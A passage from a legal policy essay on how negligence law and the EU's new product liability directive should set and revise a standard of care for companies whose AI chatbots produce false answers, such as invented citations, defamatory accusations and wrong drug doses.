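Federal regulators have also acted against companies over claims about how well their AI products perform. In early 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. The company had to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. Later that year the commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission alleged that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text.

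These cases rest on consumer protection law, which prohibits misleading advertising, so none of them decided what safeguards a careful company would have used. They still matter in a negligence case because a vendor that advertised "hallucination-free" citations, as LexisNexis once did, would find it awkward to argue that every lawyer should have expected false ones.

The same advertisement does little to excuse the lawyer. Vaquill quotes the court in *Farris* as warning that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Marketing can therefore increase a vendor's duty to its customers without reducing a lawyer's duty to the court.

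A vendor confident in its product could promise to compensate customers for errors. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's 2023 promise to protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI's output may work this way, because it gives Microsoft a reason to invest in preventing infringement. A similar promise to compensate customers for invented citations would be more convincing than an advertised percentage.

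### Small firms

The costs in the table rise and fall with the number of answers, so a small firm can usually afford them. Fixed costs are harder for it to afford. Suppose a company tests its product on 300 questions, and an employee who costs $60 an hour spends five minutes on each. The test costs $1,500. For a firm that provides 10 million answers a year, this is 0.015 cents per answer, but for one that provides 10,000 it is 15 cents.

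A small firm may reasonably test less often, or share a set of test questions with others in its trade. It can also buy a finished product and ask the supplier for test results on questions like its own. It can't reasonably offer the same high-risk answers as a large company without any of that company's safeguards. A small firm's cheapest safeguard is often to limit what the product does. For example, a pharmacy that can't afford to check what its chatbot writes about doses can have it answer questions about opening hours and refer the rest to the pharmacist.

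Demir points out that confidentiality also prevents many small law firms from sending client material to outside services, which rules out the leading hosted models for much of their work. He suggests training a small model on public court opinions and running it on the firm's own hardware. His trained model still chose a wrong ruling about a third of the time when the right one was missing, so a firm could use it to decide what to read first but not what to skip.

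### Developers who do not control deployment

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Its developer can't see the questions users ask, add a search function to somebody else's product or block a falsehood in copies people already have. It would make no sense to call the developer careless for leaving out measures that only a deployer can take.

The developer still controls the original training and what it publishes with the model. Reasonable care would include measuring how often the model guesses, publishing the results by subject, and warning against uses it is plainly unsuitable for. If the developer learns of a serious, repeated error, such as a wrong dose for a common drug, it should correct it in the next version and tell people using the old one. If the developer also offers the model through its own chatbot, it has a deployer's duties for that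 chatbot.

Most of the remaining responsibility moves to the deployer, which, unlike customers of a closed model, can read the model's internal state, set a confidence threshold or retrain the model. Once it has retrained the model, the original developer's test results may no longer apply. For example, the open model that Demir retrained on correct answers became more accurate overall but also more likely to choose a ruling when none was right.

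## Revising the standard as methods improve

OpenAI's expert in *Walters*, Christopher Jules White, gave evidence that a language model's maker could not feasibly check the model's answers for accuracy as they were produced. Nobody contradicted him, and he was largely right about the chatbot that accused Mark Walters in 2023. The same claim about a product on sale in December 2026 would be much harder to defend. A court therefore has to decide which date to use when judging what was feasible, and anyone who writes a standard of care has to keep it up to date.

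### Which date counts

Negligence law judges a company by what a reasonable company would have done at the time. Frederick Riehl used ChatGPT on 3 May 2023, but OpenAI did not file the brief quoting White until November 2024. White described the technology in the present tense, but whether OpenAI was careless towards Walters must be judged only by what was possible by May 2023.

Riehl was using GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had limited knowledge of events after 2021. He got a reply in one second that the model couldn't open his link. This version had no web connection, so it couldn't check its answers online. Such a connection was possible, since Microsoft had released a search chatbot built on an OpenAI model in February 2023. But that chatbot searched before answering, and there was little evidence by then that checking an accusation after drafting it worked.

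Chatbots now routinely search the web before they answer. In 2025, OLMoTrace took under five seconds to trace an answer through trillions of tokens of training data, and the model that Demir used to approve or reject answers cost 1.2 cents per 1,000 questions. White's claim still holds for verifying every statement in every answer, which remains expensive and raises many false alarms, but not for looking up a court case or comparing an accusation with pages the product has already fetched.

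It is less obvious when a company that runs a chatbot "acts". Under Georgia precedent, courts consider whether a safer alternative was a marketable reality when the product was designed. For a chatbot, the design date could be the day training finished, the last time staff changed the product, or the day of the false answer. The day of the answer seems right for a check that runs outside the model, because the company could have added the check the day before. An earlier date is fairer for a training method, since a company can't retrain and retest a leading model overnight.

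Jurors may find any of these dates hard to apply. If a case about a 2026 error reaches trial in 2029, they will have used 2029 products and may assume that their safeguards were always easy to build. Test results and price lists from 2026 would help correct that impression.

### When a later fix counts as evidence

In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect, and many states have similar rules. If a company starts checking its chatbot's output for accusations a month after the chatbot defames someone, the plaintiff can't argue to the jury that the company has in effect admitted its mistake. Without such a rule, a company would have a reason to leave a dangerous product unchanged until the lawsuit ended.

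The rule has exceptions, and White's evidence comes close to one of them. If the company disputes that a precaution was feasible, the plaintiff may use the later repair to show that it was. So if the company's expert testifies that real-time checks are impossible, the jury may hear about the one the company has just installed. The company would be safer arguing that the check was possible but too expensive or too unreliable at the time, and producing the tests to support this.

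Even when the jury hears about a repair, how much it proves depends on when it was made. A check added a month after the error is good evidence that the company could have had it in time, but a check that OpenAI added in 2026 would show very little about what the company could have done in May 2023.

Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the harm, so it doesn't exclude evidence that a company fixed its main chatbot but left an older product unfixed until somebody was hurt. Most federal courts don't apply the rule to other companies' changes. A competitor's check is admissible if it is relevant, and it is most relevant if it was already on the market when the defendant's product made the error.

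### Three ways to write the standard

A standard could list techniques that every company must use, set a maximum error rate, or require each company to follow a documented process for finding and reducing errors.

**A list of techniques** is the easiest standard to follow and enforce, but it quickly becomes outdated. A list based on White's evidence in 2024 would have included large amounts of training data and tuning with human feedback, but no step that checks an answer. Dickinson warns that early rules can lock in early designs, and that agencies often fail to update them because the procedure has become slow and legally risky. A list also allows token compliance, since a company could satisfy it by installing the cheapest search function. And it requires the same measures of every firm, which may be too little for a weak model and wasteful for a strong one.

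A maximum error rate lets the company choose its methods and measures the answers users receive. However, the rate depends on which questions are asked. If a product answers 10 of 100 questions wrong, its error rate is 10%. Adding 100 easy questions that it answers correctly lowers the rate to 5%, though the product hasn't changed. A company could also lower the rate by training its model on the test questions or making it decline to answer nearly everything.

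A fixed rate also becomes too lenient as models improve. Until then, it is hardest on firms with weaker models, which would have to decline more questions or leave the market. That may be right for drug doses, where a patient gains nothing from a small company's wrong answer, but it would be excessive for film recommendations.

A process duty requires a company to measure errors on its own users' questions, review the available techniques at set intervals, record why it left any of them out, and test again whenever the model changes. This duty goes out of date slowly because it covers whatever methods exist at each review. It would also have required more of OpenAI than the court did in *Walters*. White's statement that the company had gone to "great lengths" would not have been enough without a record of whether anyone had considered a check on accusations and why they had rejected it.

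The best-known US guidance is a profile of generative AI risks that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published in July 2024. It calls hallucination *confabulation*. Its suggestions include verifying the sources and citations in a system's output, both before release and during later monitoring, and not drawing conclusions about performance from narrow or anecdotal tests. The guidance is voluntary and sets no maximum rate of confabulation. A plaintiff could use it to show that a precaution was well known by a certain date. A company that followed it would have some evidence of care, but a court would still need to know whether the process led to a safer product.

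A company can satisfy a process duty with paperwork, by holding reviews and writing down plausible reasons for rejecting every safeguard, and still sell a bad product. It may also avoid tests that could produce embarrassing results, which is the effect of liability that Ramakrishnan fears.

| Form of standard | How it goes stale | How a company could game it | Effect on a firm with a weaker model |
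|---|---|---|---|
| List of techniques | Leaves out new methods and keeps redundant ones | Install a poor version | Same steps as everyone else, even if they are not enough |
| Maximum error rate | Becomes too lenient as models improve | Choose easy questions, train on the test, or decline too often | Must decline more or withdraw |
| Documented process | Slowly, if reviews are frequent | Write reasons instead of fixing errors | Can choose affordable measures, but has more errors to deal with |

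The best arrangement is a process duty for everyone, plus a short, dated list of minimum techniques for each type of product, so that a company can't use paperwork to excuse leaving out a simple lookup. Error rates should mostly show when a product needs attention. A binding limit on them makes sense only in a narrow field such as drug doses, where an independent body could draw secret test questions from real use.

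This is compatible with the adjustable duty in the Hangzhou case. In 浙江法治报, Xiao Wan, who heads a division of the Hangzhou Internet Court, favours fault-based liability because courts can build agreement about what care requires through successive judgments and revise it as the technology develops. That requires a steady supply of reasoned judgments, but most American AI defamation suits have ended in dismissal or a quiet settlement, so courts there may need a published list to help them.

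### Adding a technique to the minimum and removing one

A technique should join the minimum for a type of product when it meets four conditions.

1. At least two groups with no financial interest in it have found a benefit, using current models and realistic questions.
2. Someone has measured its side effects, including correct answers lost and time added.
3. It costs less than the harm it prevents, and a small firm can afford it or buy a product that includes it.
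4. At least three competing firms have used it in their products for six months or more.

The exact numbers are a matter of judgement. The fourth condition should not apply to a technique that is very cheap and nearly harmless, because otherwise an entire industry could avoid a duty by agreeing to do nothing, which was the danger in *The T.J. Hooper*. Companies should also have a few months to install a technique after it joins the list.

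The conditions for removing a technique should be just as explicit. Tests with the technique switched off should show that the product now makes so few of the relevant errors that the harm prevented would no longer justify the burden of using it. The result should hold for difficult questions as well as on average, and for two successive models. Someone other than the seller should confirm the findings.

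Looking up court cases is a useful test of these conditions because it is a narrow version of the check White ruled out. Riehl used such a lookup to show that the lawsuit against Walters was invented.

The first condition is easy to meet, since anyone with a database can repeat a lookup. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson have done so on a large scale, and courts have exposed many invented cases one at a time. The main side effect is false alarms about genuine cases that a database lacks. Researchers have measured these, and a carefully worded notice makes them fairly harmless.

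The lookup meets the cost condition for a legal publisher with its own database, but not for a start-up that would have to pay $100 per search. The minimum for small firms should therefore cover only free or reasonably priced databases. There is less evidence that the lookup meets the last condition, because vendors publish little about the checks they run. However, LexisNexis was already advertising linked citations in 2024, and a product can't link to a case without finding it. The exception for cheap and nearly harmless techniques covers general chatbots, whose makers publish even less.

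The lookup therefore belongs in the minimum by the end of 2026. It would not have qualified on 3 May 2023, because nobody had measured its side effects on language model output or documented its use by competing firms, and the court in *Mata* had not yet imposed sanctions. A lawsuit that recent appears in court filing records before it appears in any collection of published decisions, so the program would also have needed access to those records.

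Removing the same technique from the standard would be justified once it costs more than the harm it prevents. Suppose a lookup costs 1 cent and catches 80% of false citations, and each false citation does $50 of harm on average. The lookup is worth its cost as long as more than one citation in 4,000 is false. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the best ChatGPT model invented 1.23% of its citations, about 50 times that rate, and a later model invented 6.57%. Because a later model can do worse, removal should require good results from two successive models.

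A developer could show cheaply that the lookup had become redundant. It would need to check about 12,000 varied citations and find no false ones to be 95% confident that the rate of false citations was below one in 4,000. At 1 cent each, the lookups would cost $120, plus staff time for cases missing from the database.

### The EU's new product rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain harms caused by defective products, including software, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, a date the EU corrected from 9 December in May 2026. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, specify that AI systems count as software even when customers use them over the internet (European Union, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024).

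#### Which harms it covers

The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. Only individuals can claim, not companies. Purely financial loss and invasions of privacy don't trigger liability by themselves. Walters could not have used it to claim for harm to his reputation, and neither could the man in Hangzhou who complained of a missed university application. A patient injured by taking a dangerous dose recommended by a chatbot would have a better chance.

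Even that patient faces an obstacle, because the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. In its 2021 *Krone* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had printed a harmful health tip, which told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* suggests that AI companies could make the same argument about their models' answers. It also gives a possible reply, that a model may be a "related service", meaning a digital service that a product needs in order to work, such as traffic data in a navigation system.

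Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* lists a chatbot that induces a user to harm himself as a case the directive covers. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* says European courts will probably have to decide whether the directive covers chatbots. There is a good argument for covering a chatbot that tells a patient the wrong dose. Its software produces the sentence, whereas a newspaper prints one that a person wrote, and the recitals recognise that software can cause damage through its execution. But a court could reasonably decide that the patient was still harmed by information.

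#### What a company could not have known

Under the directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The relevant time is when the product went on the market, or any later period in which the manufacturer still controlled it.

White's evidence would not fit this defence well. He argued that OpenAI could not prevent every hallucination, but the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the problem. OpenAI was warning users about false answers in 2023, so it knew of the general danger. A company might have more success arguing that nobody could have discovered a specific fault, such as a wrong dose that appears only when a user mentions two rare conditions together.

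Feasibility still matters earlier, when the court decides whether the product was defective. The test is the safety that the public is entitled to expect. A court might decide that people can't expect a general chatbot to be right about everything, but can expect a medical service to check a dose. A warning doesn't stop an otherwise defective product from counting as defective, so disclaimers are less useful here than they were in Georgia.

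The directive also gives claimants more help with proof than Walters had. Once they present enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose its relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. These rules weaken one reason for hiding test results, although a company that never ran tests would have none to disclose.

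#### Updates and national laws

Under the directive, neither a better product nor an update proves by itself that an earlier version was defective. This limits what a court may conclude, whereas the similar American rule, Rule 407, limits what a jury may hear. The directive is much stricter about missing updates. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but it loses that defence if the cause was its own software, or its failure to supply an update needed for safety, while the product was still under its control. Control lasts for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, so a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers always retains control of it.

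Products already on the market remain under the EU's 1985 directive, and lawyers disputed whether that law covered software. A major update can bring an old product under the new rules, because the recitals treat a substantially modified product as new on the day of the change. Routine corrections probably would not qualify, because the change generally has to alter the product's performance or purpose in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also create or increase a danger.

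People can rely on a directive against a private company only after their country has turned it into national law. Late in the summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, and 12 that had published none. Germany has since finished, and Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that its law covers apps, cloud services and AI systems from 9 December. Austria is late, and its government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

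Countries may also exclude the state-of-knowledge defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for all products except genetically engineered ones.

### Old models still on sale

Companies often sell an old model alongside its successor because the old one is cheaper, or because customers have tested their own products with it. A hospital that has spent months testing one version has good reason to avoid a sudden replacement. The new model may also be worse at the customer's task, as when GPT-5.1 invented more citations than GPT-4o. A duty to move every customer to the latest model could therefore add errors.

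A better test is whether the old product, with all its checks, meets the current minimum. Many checks run outside the model, so a company can often add one without changing the model version a customer has tested. If the product still falls short, the company should restrict it to uses where mistakes do little harm, or give customers notice and withdraw it. If the product repeats a dose known to be wrong, the company should not wait out a long notice period before withdrawing it.

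A lower price can justify some additional errors, but not many. Suppose an old model saves 1 cent per answer but produces three more harmful falsehoods per 100,000 answers than the new one, each doing $500 of harm. The extra harm is 1.5 cents per answer, which is more than the saving. If a 0.2-cent check prevents 60% of that extra harm, the remaining harm and the check together cost 0.8 cents, which is less than the saving, so the company can reasonably continue to sell the old model.

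A company that still sold GPT-3.5 Turbo for legal research today could not rely on what White said about it in 2024. The model would be the same, but the company could now add a case lookup between the model and the user.

Developers of downloadable models can't withdraw the copies people already have, but they can stop offering the old version, publish a warning, and release a corrected version. The EU directive leaves some doubt about how long developers remain in control, because they can offer an update but can't make anyone install it. Deployers who keep using an old copy after a clear safety warning would have much less excuse.

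### Pioneers and laggards

Some critics fear that a rising standard punishes companies that improve safety. If a firm spends heavily on a new check, lawyers may use it as evidence against the firm's older products. Competitors may also prefer that the firm keep the check secret. Xiao warns of a chilling effect if courts impose heavy strict liability while the technology is young. Dickinson adds that the largest companies have the most influence over technology rules, so they may support requirements that smaller rivals can't meet.

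The opposite fear is that custom protects companies that do nothing. If the law requires only what most firms do, each can safely wait for the others to act. European politicians are now having a version of this argument. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive, and *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over reviving it. One Green member objected that when a phone charger explodes in your house, "we never call it innovative". *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps left by the withdrawal and the renewed calls for legislation.

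The conditions for adding a technique address much of the first fear. A pioneer's invention doesn't become compulsory until independent tests support it and several firms use it, unless it is very cheap and nearly harmless. Rule 407 and the EU's treatment of better products also protect the pioneer. The pioneer could still be liable for withholding a proven check from another of its products, but that hardly penalizes innovation.

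The weight given to industry custom should depend on who suffers from the errors. Customers can compare chatbots on general accuracy, and developers have competed on it. GPT-6 Astra gave about half as many wrong answers on the AA-Omniscience benchmark as its predecessor, without a court ordering OpenAI to improve. Lawyers who risk sanctions also have good reason to demand better citations. In those markets, competitors' practices are a reasonable guide to what is possible and worth paying for.

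Companies gain little by protecting strangers whom their chatbots falsely accuse, which may be why checks on accusations have developed more slowly than search or citations. Courts should therefore give industry custom the least weight when the victims are strangers, and should be most willing in those cases to require a cheap safeguard before the rest of the industry has adopted it.
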